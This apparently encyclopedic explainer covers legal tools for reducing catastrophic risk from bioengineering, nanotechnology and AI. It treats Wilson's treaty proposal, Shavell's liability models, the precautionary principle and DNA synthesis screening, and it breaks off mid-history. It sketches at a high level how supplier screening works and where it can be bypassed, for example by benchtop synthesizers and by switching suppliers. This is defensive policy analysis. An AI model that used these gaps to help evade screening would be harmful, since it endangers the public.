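# Regulatory tools for reducing catastrophic risk from emerging technologies

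## Which tools are meant, and what are they for?

Regulatory tools for catastrophic risk are the legal measures that a government or an international body can use to keep a new technology from causing a worldwide disaster. Governments have long used most of these tools for other risks. They require cars to have certain features, make drug companies get approval before selling a drug, and fine people for speeding even on an empty road. Governments have only more recently applied such measures to events that could kill millions or billions of people and that mostly have never happened.

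Seven of these tools appear together in a law article, *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013). Grant Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), found that existing treaties did not fit them, and proposed an international regime to fill the gap. His list of tools is short, and general enough to apply to other technologies, but he gives almost no argument for it.

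### Catastrophes and emerging technologies

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. Nobody has settled how large the share must be. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) lists some proposed thresholds. One author sets the threshold at the death of more than a quarter of all people, which is about two billion today. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a standard volume on the subject, place it somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. Even the top of their range is two hundred times smaller than two billion. The US Congress, in the U.S. Code (2022), used a definition without numbers, covering events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid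 impacts, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. An existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of human extinction. Wilson also counts the risk of any severe and permanent loss in the quality of human life.

Baum and Wilson explain that a risk is usually measured by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is as large a risk as the certain death of eight thousand. This is why people who study catastrophic risks worry about events they consider unlikely.

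*What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), a review of innovation studies, defines an emerging technology by five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence (the field persists as a recognisable thing), prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Because most of the impact lies in the future, a regulator has to write rules without the kind of accident statistics that a road-safety agency uses.

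Wilson's most concrete example is the H5N1 strain of bird flu. It had killed about 60 percent of the people with reported infections (an overestimate of its death rate, since many infections go unreported), but only 346 people in all, because it spreads poorly between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a scientist in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison made a similar strain. The researchers argued that the virus might mutate this way in nature, and that studying the mutation first could help in making a vaccine. Research that can serve both protection and harm is called "dual use", and it is why simply forbidding everything dangerous is rarely attractive.

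Nanotechnology means building materials and devices at a scale of one to a hundred nanometres; a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide. More than 800 products, including sunscreens and paints, already contained nanomaterials when Wilson wrote. He thought these materials could cause a global catastrophe if they became pervasive and then turned out to be toxic. He also described a more extreme scenario, known as "grey goo", in which a tiny machine copies itself without limit until it engulfs the Earth. Such machines existed only in computer models at the time, and Wilson reported that others considered runaway copying extremely unlikely and nanotech weapons a more immediate danger.

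For AI, the example is a machine that is more intelligent than people, can rewrite its own program and has some control over weapons or transport. A programming error, or a goal that conflicts with human interests, could then cause vast damage. Wilson saw this as a future risk. His examples of current AI were a computer that had won a television quiz and a self-driving car that had driven 140,000 miles. In 2013, he considered bioengineering the only immediate global catastrophic risk.

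### A treaty, an expert body and a trigger

Wilson wanted a treaty that binds every state, since work that one country forbids can move to another. He notes that the physicist Richard Seed threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States outlawed human cloning. Under the treaty, a body of experts would hold general authority over technologies that pose a global catastrophic risk, though states could vote to overrule it. Wilson suggested as one model the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces regulations under environmental statutes passed by Congress. Similarly, states would agree on general duties, and the experts would choose the tools.

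Wilson did not think that ordinary courts could do this job, and he cited the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN started up in 2008. Some opponents feared that it would create a black hole and asked courts in several countries to stop it, but all of them failed. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the plaintiffs had shown at most "potential adverse consequences", when the law required a "credible threat of harm". The judges may have been right about the collider, but Wilson objected to their test. A court that considers only how likely a harm is, and not how large it would be, would also reject a well-founded fear of a very improbable disaster. He also objected that nearly all the safety reports had come from CERN's own scientists.

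The expert body's powers would need a trigger. Wilson proposed "reasonable grounds for concern", a phrase he took from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify action before the science is certain. In Wilson's version it would work in steps:

1. States decide how much risk is acceptable.
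2. The experts examine the available data on a technology and judge whether there are reasonable grounds for concern that its risk exceeds that level.
3. If there are, every state must impose the required measures, which can go as far as a prohibition until further research.
4. The developer may continue only by rebutting the concern.

His example is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground. The company would bear the burden of showing that the worry about the swarm was unfounded.

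That last step shifts the burden of proof. Wilson observes that catastrophic risks are almost never testable, because nobody can allow the event to happen. If neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden loses. He therefore offers a different rule for technologies whose probability of disaster no research could establish. Experts would identify an extremely bad worst case and require steps against it, however unlikely, provided that the cost is modest. One such step would be an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. He also considers restricting the synthesis of certain highly fatal viruses until experts can prove that a vaccine would prevent deaths on a global scale.

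European practice is more guarded. The European Commission explained that where the law requires approval before sale, a business must do the scientific work to show that its product is safe. Elsewhere, it said, authorities may place the burden of proof on a producer in a specific case, "but this cannot be made a general rule". According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must in most cases demonstrate the danger of a product on the market, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle and reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

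Wilson's scheme does not directly contradict any of that, since the burden would shift only after experts had made a finding about a particular technology. But under his scheme the shift would follow automatically from the finding, while the European Commission wants a separate decision each time. The Commission also insists that precautionary measures be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, open to review as the science develops, and adopted only after a look at costs and benefits. Wilson says much less about such limits in his outline. A body that shifted the burden automatically without them could stop a great deal of harmless work.

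### The seven tools

Once the trigger has operated, the experts could choose among these:

1. A technical restriction is a rule on what a product must or must not be able to do. New cars must have seat belts.
2. A permit requirement forbids anyone to begin until an authority has agreed. A driver needs a licence, and a company needs authorisation before it sells a new medicine.
3. A ban forbids the activity altogether, as many countries forbid builders to use asbestos. A temporary ban is a moratorium, ideally with a stated condition for lifting it.
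4. A reporting requirement obliges people to tell the authority what they are doing or what has gone wrong. Doctors must report cases of certain infectious diseases.
5. Laboratory safety rules set the standard of containment, meaning the physical, technical and procedural barriers that keep a dangerous organism or system inside a facility. Restaurant kitchens work under a modest version, with rules on temperature and hand-washing and an inspector who checks.
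6. An impact statement is a written assessment of an activity's likely effects that must exist before the activity gets approval. Before building a motorway, planners study what it will do to noise, wildlife and nearby homes.
7. Liability without harm is a penalty, order or payment for creating a risk or breaching a safety duty, whether or not injury follows. A speeding fine is the everyday case. Wilson's wording is "liability mechanisms to punish violators whether or not their activities cause any harm".

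Several tools can apply to a single product. Wilson endorses a suggestion by the Harvard biologist George Church about DNA synthesizers, machines that make physical DNA from a genetic sequence on a computer. Church wanted owners to hold a licence, which is a permit requirement. He also wanted each machine to carry an electronic locator, which gives the authority information, and to block the production of dangerous sequences, which is a technical restriction.

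The tools differ in what they act on and in when they act.

| Tool | What it acts on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical restriction | Product | Before release |
| Permit requirement | Activity, sometimes a product | Before development or before release |
| Ban or moratorium | Activity | Before development; it can also halt work in progress |
| Reporting requirement | Information | During development |
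| Laboratory safety rules | Facility | During development |
| Impact statement | Information | Before development |
| Liability without harm | Money | After a breach |

Some of these placements are rough. A reporting duty can continue long after a product goes on sale, and an authority can demand an impact statement before release as well as before development. Timing matters more for some technologies than others. An engineered virus is dangerous as soon as it exists in a laboratory, so a rule that applies only just before public release comes too late. Most exposure to a nanomaterial in sunscreen comes after sale, so a check just before release can still prevent it.

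### Before harm or after it, binding or voluntary

Lawyers distinguish regulation before harm (*ex ante* regulation) from liability after harm (*ex post* liability). Regulation lets an authority act on a breach before any accident, while liability creates a duty to pay only once someone has been injured. Wilson recounts that a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain probably began with a leaky pipe at a laboratory, and that the pipe had known problems. An inspector with power to regulate before harm could have ordered the repair before the outbreak, whereas a farmer relying on liability could sue only after the herd was sick.

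Despite its name, liability without harm belongs with inspection. It requires payment, as a lawsuit can, but nobody has to be injured first. Wilson's own plan for laboratories includes both substantial fines for a facility that fails to meet safety regulations and financial liability for a government whose failure to regulate its facilities leads to significant damage. Only the fines could apply before a global catastrophe, and afterwards there may be nobody left to pay or collect.

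Tools can also be either binding rules or voluntary guidance, which international lawyers call hard law and soft law. The ferret experiments show the difference. According to Wilson, guidelines in the United States and Europe recommended the highest level of containment for work of this kind. Neither laboratory met that standard, but because it was only a recommendation, neither broke a binding rule. Canada later made the same level compulsory for laboratory-made H5 viruses.

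Voluntary guidance can work. When the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold data from the flu experiments, the journals complied, although the board had no power to compel them. Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, adds that the studies were later published with the board's support. But this single episode involved two prominent journals, so it is weak evidence of how an obscure, unmonitored laboratory would behave. Baum and Wilson see soft law as a sensible start when states will not yet sign a treaty, but doubt that it protects well enough against a global catastrophe. Binding agreements, however, are hard to get. At a 2012 meeting under the Convention on Biological Diversity, some countries sought a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic biology, but the final agreement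 only urged states to take a precautionary approach.

Wilson names all seven tools in one sentence and develops only a few. He wants mandatory reporting by states and industry, with annual public reports on safety. He would have dangerous facilities register internationally, announce certain activities in advance and open their records to inspectors, much as US law already requires food facilities to register with the Food and Drug Administration. For laboratories, he proposes compulsory containment levels, regular inspection, protection against theft, and a limit on the number of laboratories so that regulators can keep up. He gives no amount for a fine, does not say what an impact statement should contain, and offers no evidence that any of the seven has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The case for each tool has to come from later scholarship and from places that have used it, mostly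 against smaller dangers.

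## Why act before any harm has happened?

Most accident law applies only after somebody has been hurt. A regulator who acts earlier has to pay for inspections and may forbid things that would never have hurt anyone, so acting early needs a justification. The standard economic justification comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who asked in two papers published in 1984 when society should rely on liability after harm and when on regulation before it.

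### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run. The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives examples.

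Liability leaves decisions about safety to whoever creates the risk, which makes sense when they know the most about it. A homeowner, for example, can judge better than any agency how likely a tree in their garden is to fall on a neighbour's garage. Regulation works better when everyone can see the danger, as with explosives in a road tunnel, or when judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that a firm may lack.

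Ability to pay matters because a hotel fire or a dam collapse can cost more than the owner has. The chance of a lawsuit matters because some harms are hard to trace. A man with lung cancer may not know whether his workplace, his medical X-rays or bad luck caused it. Other harms take decades to appear, or are spread across so many people that no victim finds it worth suing. Liability costs less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year.

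If a technology caused a worldwide disaster, those responsible might be unable to pay for the harm and hard to sue, and both are reasons to regulate it beforehand. An engineered pandemic would cost more than any laboratory owns, and scientists might argue for years about whether it came from a laboratory at all. A bad enough disaster might leave no working courts. The case for regulation is less clear when it comes to knowledge, because a laboratory knows its own equipment and staff better than any agency does, though it may be a poor judge of the danger to everybody else.

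### The model

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, written x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society wants the combined cost of care and expected harm to be as small as possible, so it minimises

x + p(x)h.

The best level of care is the point where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. A firm that faces only liability minimises a different sum:

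x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

Here q is the chance that someone sues once harm has occurred, and y is the firm's assets. min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. The two sums have the same form, so the firm takes the care that would be right for society if the harm were only q · min(h, y). Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes no more care as the harm grows, so a firm with $20 billion takes the same care over a possible $1 trillion accident as over a $20 billion one.

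A regulator can order care directly, so the firm's assets and the chance of a lawsuit do not matter. But in the model the regulator does not know how much harm each firm could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the care that suits a firm of average danger, which means safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

It is often best to use both a regulatory standard and liability. Every firm must meet the standard, and the more dangerous firms go beyond it because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which spares the safer firms some unnecessary precautions.

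Shavell illustrates this with firms whose accidents would do from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If regulation is used alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives his results for three combinations of firms' assets and their chance of being sued.

| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Better tool, if society uses only one | Best standard when liability also applies | Firms that the standard affects |
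|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

If firms have assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the threat of lawsuits doesn't lead any of them to take more care than the regulatory standard requires, so regulation alone is enough. If every firm could pay in full for the harm it caused and were certain to be sued, liability alone would produce the ideal level of care.

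He then extends the model to firms that misjudge the risk because part of the harm depends on a fact only the regulator knows, such as how poisonous a substance is. Firms that underestimate the harm take too little care even when they could pay for it, so the best standard rises. In his example, firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of suit. The best standard alongside liability is $70 if they estimate the harm correctly and $81 if it is $10,000 greater than they think. If it is $10,000 less than they think, the best standard is zero, because the firms already take more than enough care.

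Even the least wealthy firm in that table could pay for more than half of the worst accident, whereas a firm that caused a catastrophe could pay for a much smaller share. But the model assumes that the regulator knows how much safety each dollar of care buys, and nobody knows that precisely for an engineered virus or a new kind of AI system. The result therefore shows that liability will do too little about such risks, but not that a regulator would choose the right precautions.

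### When the firm cannot pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 the same as one that would cost $30,000, since either would take everything. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. A safety rule can correct the underspending, but it does not stop the company from building a plant that should not exist, because the company still pays only for compliance and not for the expected damage.

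Whether a firm takes proper care also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so taking care only reduces its chance of having to pay. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. Negligence can therefore give some firms enough reason to take proper care even when their assets are less than the harm they could do.

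The threat of liability cannot persuade a firm to take a precaution if the possible damage exceeds the firm's assets by enough. In an invented example, a firm with $20 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $300 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. This would reduce society's expected loss from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, saving far more than the precaution costs. But the firm can lose only its $20 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $100 million a year.

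The firm's calculation is different because it can lose at most $20 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts its expected payment from 1 percent of $20 billion to 0.5 percent, which saves it $100 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability altogether, which saves it at most $200 million. Both savings are less than the precaution's $300 million cost, so the firm doesn't take it. If there were only a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, the savings would fall to $50 million and $100 million. If a lawsuit were certain, the firm would need at least $30 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost under negligence, and $60 billion under strict liability.

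A rule that requires the precaution avoids this problem, because the firm can easily afford $300 million. The example leaves out motives other than money, and managers presumably do not want to die in a disaster they caused. But their lives and reputations are also a tiny part of a worldwide loss, so they would still have far less at stake than the world as a whole.

The judgment-proof problem depends on a firm's assets relative to the damage it could cause, so it can apply even to large firms when the potential harm is catastrophic. A company worth $20 billion could not cover the damage from a trillion-dollar disaster. For ordinary dangers, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, fairly point out that the problem applies best to small firms. Governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and insurance, so the problem may not explain much of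 the regulation that exists.

Could something short of regulation close the gap? Shavell goes through the candidates:

- **Compulsory insurance** works if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. If it cannot, insurance may make things worse. A utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover may cut back on inspections and training, since the insurer will pay.
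- **A minimum level of assets** keeps out firms that could not pay. But it also excludes some that ought to operate. A chemical plant might have expected accident losses of $100,000 and be willing to pay that, yet lack the $2 million that a law demands.
- **Liability for parent companies or shareholders** brings more money within reach, and helps if those people can control what the firm does.
- **Criminal penalties** threaten people with prison when they have no more money to lose, though prison is expensive for society.

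Insurance and wider liability cannot fully cover a large enough disaster, because insurers and parent companies, like the firm itself, have limited assets. Fines for unsafe conduct and damages after near misses could also help, because they apply while the firm can still pay.

### Is it cheaper to wait for an accident?

Shavell also made the strongest economic case for waiting. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), he asks how a city should get restaurants to install sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-run chance of a fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth installing.

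Suppose it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers. Inspectors who visit every restaurant spend $500 on each, whereas under the negligence rule, a court checks only after a fire. A restaurant without sprinklers faces a 4 percent chance of paying $100,000, an expected cost of $4,000, so it installs them. Fires then happen at only 1 percent of restaurants, so the expected cost of checking is 1 percent of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

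The comparison is a little unfair to inspectors, who can make random visits. If the fine for missing sprinklers is $100,000, a 2 percent chance of a visit is enough to make a restaurant comply, and enforcement costs $10 per restaurant. Waiting is still cheaper, but by $5 instead of $495. This is because the chance of a court case is 4 percent without sprinklers, which is enough to persuade the owner to install them, but only 1 percent once they are installed, and the city pays for cases at that lower rate. Random inspections have to continue at the same rate even when every restaurant complies.

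The saving also lets courts examine details that no rulebook could list. Shavell mentions paper decorations hung too close to hot halogen lamps, which New York's fire code does not appear to cover but a court would certainly ask about after a fire. He concludes that a firm should not escape liability merely because it followed the regulations, since the regulators will have left out many worthwhile precautions.

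The saving largely disappears when the injurer cannot afford to pay for the first accident, because the paper's proof assumes that the injurer's assets exceed the harm. In a footnote, Shavell considers a restaurant with only $10,000. Its expected liability without sprinklers is 4 percent of $10,000, or $400. That is less than the cost of sprinklers, whether $3,000, as in the footnote, or $2,000, so the restaurant does not install them. An inspector can still make it comply, because it can afford both the sprinklers and a fine large enough to matter. The firm in the trillion-dollar example could cover even less of the harm, 2 percent compared with the restaurant's 10 percent.

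Inspections also cost little compared with what is at stake. Suppose a thorough inspection of the dangerous firm costs $10 million a year, which is another invented figure. Waiting for the disaster would save at most that amount and forgo a precaution with a net benefit of $4.7 billion a year.

Shavell's argument about enforcement costs is somewhat stronger if the regulator cannot tell which firms are dangerous. If only one firm in a thousand poses the trillion-dollar risk, inspecting them all every year would cost $10 billion, more than the precaution is worth. Random inspections would help, provided the dangerous firm knows it is dangerous. With a $1 billion fine, a 30 percent chance of inspection would be just enough to make a $300 million precaution worthwhile for that firm, and the inspections would cost $3 billion. A cheap initial test to identify the few dangerous firms would save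 much more. Enforcement costs are therefore a good reason to inspect some firms more than others, but they do not justify waiting for a catastrophe.

Liability can still be useful when a risk is catastrophic. A firm that couldn't pay for a catastrophe may be able to pay for smaller accidents, and the fear of being sued over those may lead it to train its staff better and repair its equipment. Some of that care would presumably make a catastrophe less likely too.

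### The precautionary principle

Unlike in the trillion-dollar example, the probabilities are unknown for most emerging technologies. In such cases, governments turn to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay but leaves governments to decide what is worth doing. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, contains a strong version. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of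 proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Wilson's trigger lies between the two because it shifts the burden only after an expert finding.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), accepted the weak form but objected to the strong one because precautions carry risks too. A government that keeps a new medicine off the market protects people from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease it treats. If every threat of harm calls for a precaution, the strong principle forbids both taking the precaution and doing nothing. He argued that it seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks.

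Nuclear power is a good test of this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of managing such risks, puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl accident at about 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths. It compares this with an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. On those figures, a country that rejected nuclear power as a precaution and burned coal instead would have chosen the deadlier option. Even three accidents like Chernobyl every year would kill about 12,100 people, fewer than American coal pollution killed in 2010.

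Sunstein's argument shows that a regulator must consider the risks of both acting and not acting, but not that those risks are equal. In the invented example, the precaution would be worthwhile unless its side effects did $4.7 billion of damage a year. Sunstein also proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, under which a government may take special care against the worst case even if nobody can assign it a probability, so long as it pays attention to the cost. The coal comparison also holds only if the rest of the world can survive the worst nuclear accident and learn from it. Three Chernobyls a year would be terrible, but the world could still switch to another source of energy.

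The $300 million precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 0.03 percentage points. A regulator can judge that without knowing whether the original chance was 1 percent or 5 percent. A sceptic can reply that anyone with a frightening story could claim a reduction that small, and that a regulator who believed every such story would soon have spent the whole economy on precautions. The arithmetic works only if someone first separates the credible stories from the others, and experts may disagree about which those are. The weak form's attention to cost therefore matters, because a regulator can justify a cheap precaution with limited evidence but needs much more to ban a useful technology.

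### Too early to know, too late to control

The Collingridge dilemma, described by the British historian of science David Collingridge, affects any attempt to regulate a new technology. Early in a technology's development, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm the technology will do. Later the harm is plain, but companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist change.

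*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument about fisheries by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take without ruining the stock, and those who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate. So although the danger is familiar, uncertainty leads to overfishing even where a law exists to prevent it. A regulator of a profitable new technology should expect the same pressure.

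According to the article, rich democracies have reduced many technological risks since the 1970s, so regulation is not hopeless at every stage, as the dilemma would imply if taken literally. In some cases they succeeded because a new technology posed a familiar danger. A new factory process may be hard to understand, but the sulphur it emits behaves like any other sulphur. Governments also let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean up the exhaust, and the rules largely caught up with the problem.

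Civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded in a different way. Their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so nobody could calculate the risk well in advance. But the dangerous equipment sits in fairly few places, competent organisations run it, and engineers can add several layers of protection to keep one failure from leading to the next. Operators also learn something about large failures by studying small ones closely. According to the article, the 2011 Fukushima accident is projected to cause about zero radiation deaths because of an aggressive evacuation, though the evacuation itself killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Collingridge had considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma.

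These successes are less reassuring for catastrophic risk. The article acknowledges that catching up late counts as success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage. Society can still clean up exhaust fumes after a ten-year delay, though many people will have died in the meantime, but it would have no such second chance after an engineered virus had spread around the world.

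The article also lists the kinds of risk that governments have handled badly: those that work through a newly discovered mechanism, those that depend on how people and politicians respond, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. An unfamiliar nanomaterial could fall into the first group, and AI fits the last very well. An engineered virus is in some ways easier to handle, because doctors already understand how infections spread and, according to the article, societies have managed the risks of research itself comparatively well. It would be odd to apply the same rules to all three at the same time.

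The dilemma is therefore a better argument for early, revisable rules than for having no early rules. Requiring developers to test for a danger and disclose the results adds knowledge while the technology is still easy to control. A detailed design standard written before anyone understands the technology could lock in the wrong design, and the firms that had built to it would then defend it.

### Permissionless innovation

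Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued against early regulation in general in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He wrote that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that society should deal with most problems as they arise, through courts, competition and changing habits. He thought anyone who wants to restrict an invention should first have to make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. His main example is the internet, which grew in the United States without anyone needing a licence to open a website.

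There are two arguments against acting early. First, when a regulator wrongly blocks a good product, the people it would have helped never find out, whereas the victims of a wrongly approved product can be identified. Slow approval therefore does harm that appears in no accident statistics. Second, people discover what a technology does by using it, so a rule that prevents its use also prevents the discovery. Early regulation may thus prolong the stage of Collingridge's dilemma in which nobody understands the technology.

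Thierer's argument is persuasive for most inventions. A bad website or a poorly designed kitchen gadget does limited harm, the victims can sue, and the next version is better. But most of the remedies he relies on fail in Shavell's model when the harm exceeds the firm's assets, and people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Thierer does allow restrictions where the harm would be serious, so he and Wilson really disagree about how strong the case for a restriction must be and who has to make it. If the disaster itself would be the first good evidence of a danger, requiring compelling evidence beforehand has the same effect as permitting the technology.

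Rules set in advance can sometimes encourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider a company that might build a nuclear plant with a safe design. Courts make mistakes, and if the company fears that a court will wrongly call the design unsafe after an accident, it may decide not to build, even though the country would be better off with the plant. A regulator can remove some of that fear by examining the design first and limiting the company's liability. In a later version of their paper, they conclude that such standards can make society better off by reducing the risk of litigation, provided that innovation is worth more to society than to the innovator.

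This conflicts with Shavell's view that obeying the rules should not protect a firm from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would fully protect an approved firm from liability only if its activity is worth more to society than the harm it would be expected to do without proper precautions. For other activities, they would still make an approved firm pay reduced damages if regulators sometimes mistake an unsafe design for a safe one. They think full protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes. The firm in the trillion-dollar example would do $10 billion of expected harm a year without its precaution, so its work would have to be worth more than $10 billion a year to qualify for full protection.

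## Can the product itself be made safer by rule?

A technical restriction works even on a firm that could never pay for a disaster, because it changes what the firm's product can do. Regulators write such restrictions in two ways. A design standard requires a particular part or method, such as seat belts in cars. A performance standard requires a result and lets the maker choose the method, such as keeping the force on a dummy's chest below a limit in a test crash at a certain speed.

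Inspectors can easily check compliance with a design standard, but the standard keeps requiring the old part after engineers have found a better one. A performance standard lets makers adopt the better part at once, but somebody has to devise the test, and for a new technology there may not be one. American suppliers of synthetic DNA faced this problem in autumn 2026. Under a federal standard, they were due to switch on 13 October from looking for DNA that resembles something on a government list to looking for DNA that does something dangerous. The government had promised guidance on how to do this before the deadline but had still not issued any by 2 October, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

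Most laboratories order DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which makes it and ships it. Governments and companies have spent more than twenty years working out what these suppliers should refuse to make, so there is more experience to draw on than with most restrictions on emerging technologies.

### A narrow point in the supply chain

A restriction is easiest to enforce when a few firms supply something that every user needs. To remove lead from petrol, for example, a government can inspect a few dozen refineries instead of monitoring millions of drivers.

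DNA synthesis has some of the same advantage. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made a working poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, explain that the result did not surprise biologists, who had known the main steps since the early 1980s. But it changed the policy debate because it meant that locking up virus samples was no longer enough. Nobody can take the published sequences off the internet, but a sequence does nothing until someone turns it into a molecule, so Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint.

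DNA synthesis is harder to control at a single point than a refinery's output, though. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some laboratories also make DNA on their own benchtop synthesizers, so no supplier sees the order. And Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), points out that biologists have many ways of altering DNA without synthesising it from scratch. A screening rule can therefore close only one route to a dangerous organism, though probably the most convenient one for somebody who cannot get a sample.

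### What happens to an order

Suppliers differ in the details, but careful ones follow roughly the same steps:

1. Software compares the order with databases of known DNA. It looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA that help to make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, or that belong to an organism on a government list.
2. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews it. Many matches are innocent, because harmless organisms share a good deal of DNA with dangerous ones.
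3. If the match is real, the supplier investigates the customer. It checks that the institution exists, that the person works there and that the stated use makes sense.
4. The supplier then fills the order or refuses it. In the United States, it can take an unresolved suspicion to the FBI.

Some checks on customers come earlier. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body, member suppliers collect contact details for orders and compare customers' names with government lists. They also promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories.

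The second step is expensive because dangerous orders are so rare. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose for illustration that one order in a million is dangerous, and that the software catches 95 percent of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 dangerous ones, so only about one flagged order in 10,500 would be dangerous.

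If each review costs $100, suppliers spend about $1 million on reviews per million orders, or a dollar an order. That is trivial for a long gene but not for a short fragment that sells for a few dollars. Epstein and colleagues report that when the US Department of Health and Human Services asked for comments in 2020, respondents said screening had become a much larger share of total costs. Expert staff stay expensive while DNA gets cheaper. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 percent would not reduce the cost of reviews, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce it by 90 percent. Cutting false alarms could also improve safety, since a reviewer who has cleared thousands of harmless orders in a row may well approve a dangerous one.

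The customer check must then separate most of the harmless orders the software flagged from the dangerous ones. Suppose it clears 99 percent of the harmless orders but also 10 percent of the dangerous ones. Roughly 120 harmless orders would remain under suspicion for every dangerous one, which is few enough for the police to investigate. But the two steps together would stop only 85.5 percent of dangerous orders.

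A refused customer can also try another supplier, so a refusal that nobody reports may achieve little. If ten suppliers each had an independent 5 percent chance of missing the same dangerous order, the chance that at least one would miss it would be about 40 percent. That figure is only a rough guide, because many suppliers use similar software and databases, so their mistakes would not be independent.

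### From an honour system to a legal duty

In 2004, George Church circulated one of the first proposals to screen every order for synthetic DNA. A few companies were already screening voluntarily, but many were not, as a *Guardian* reporter found in 2006 when he ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. The fragment had 78 of the virus's 185,000 letters and posed very little danger, but it embarrassed the industry.

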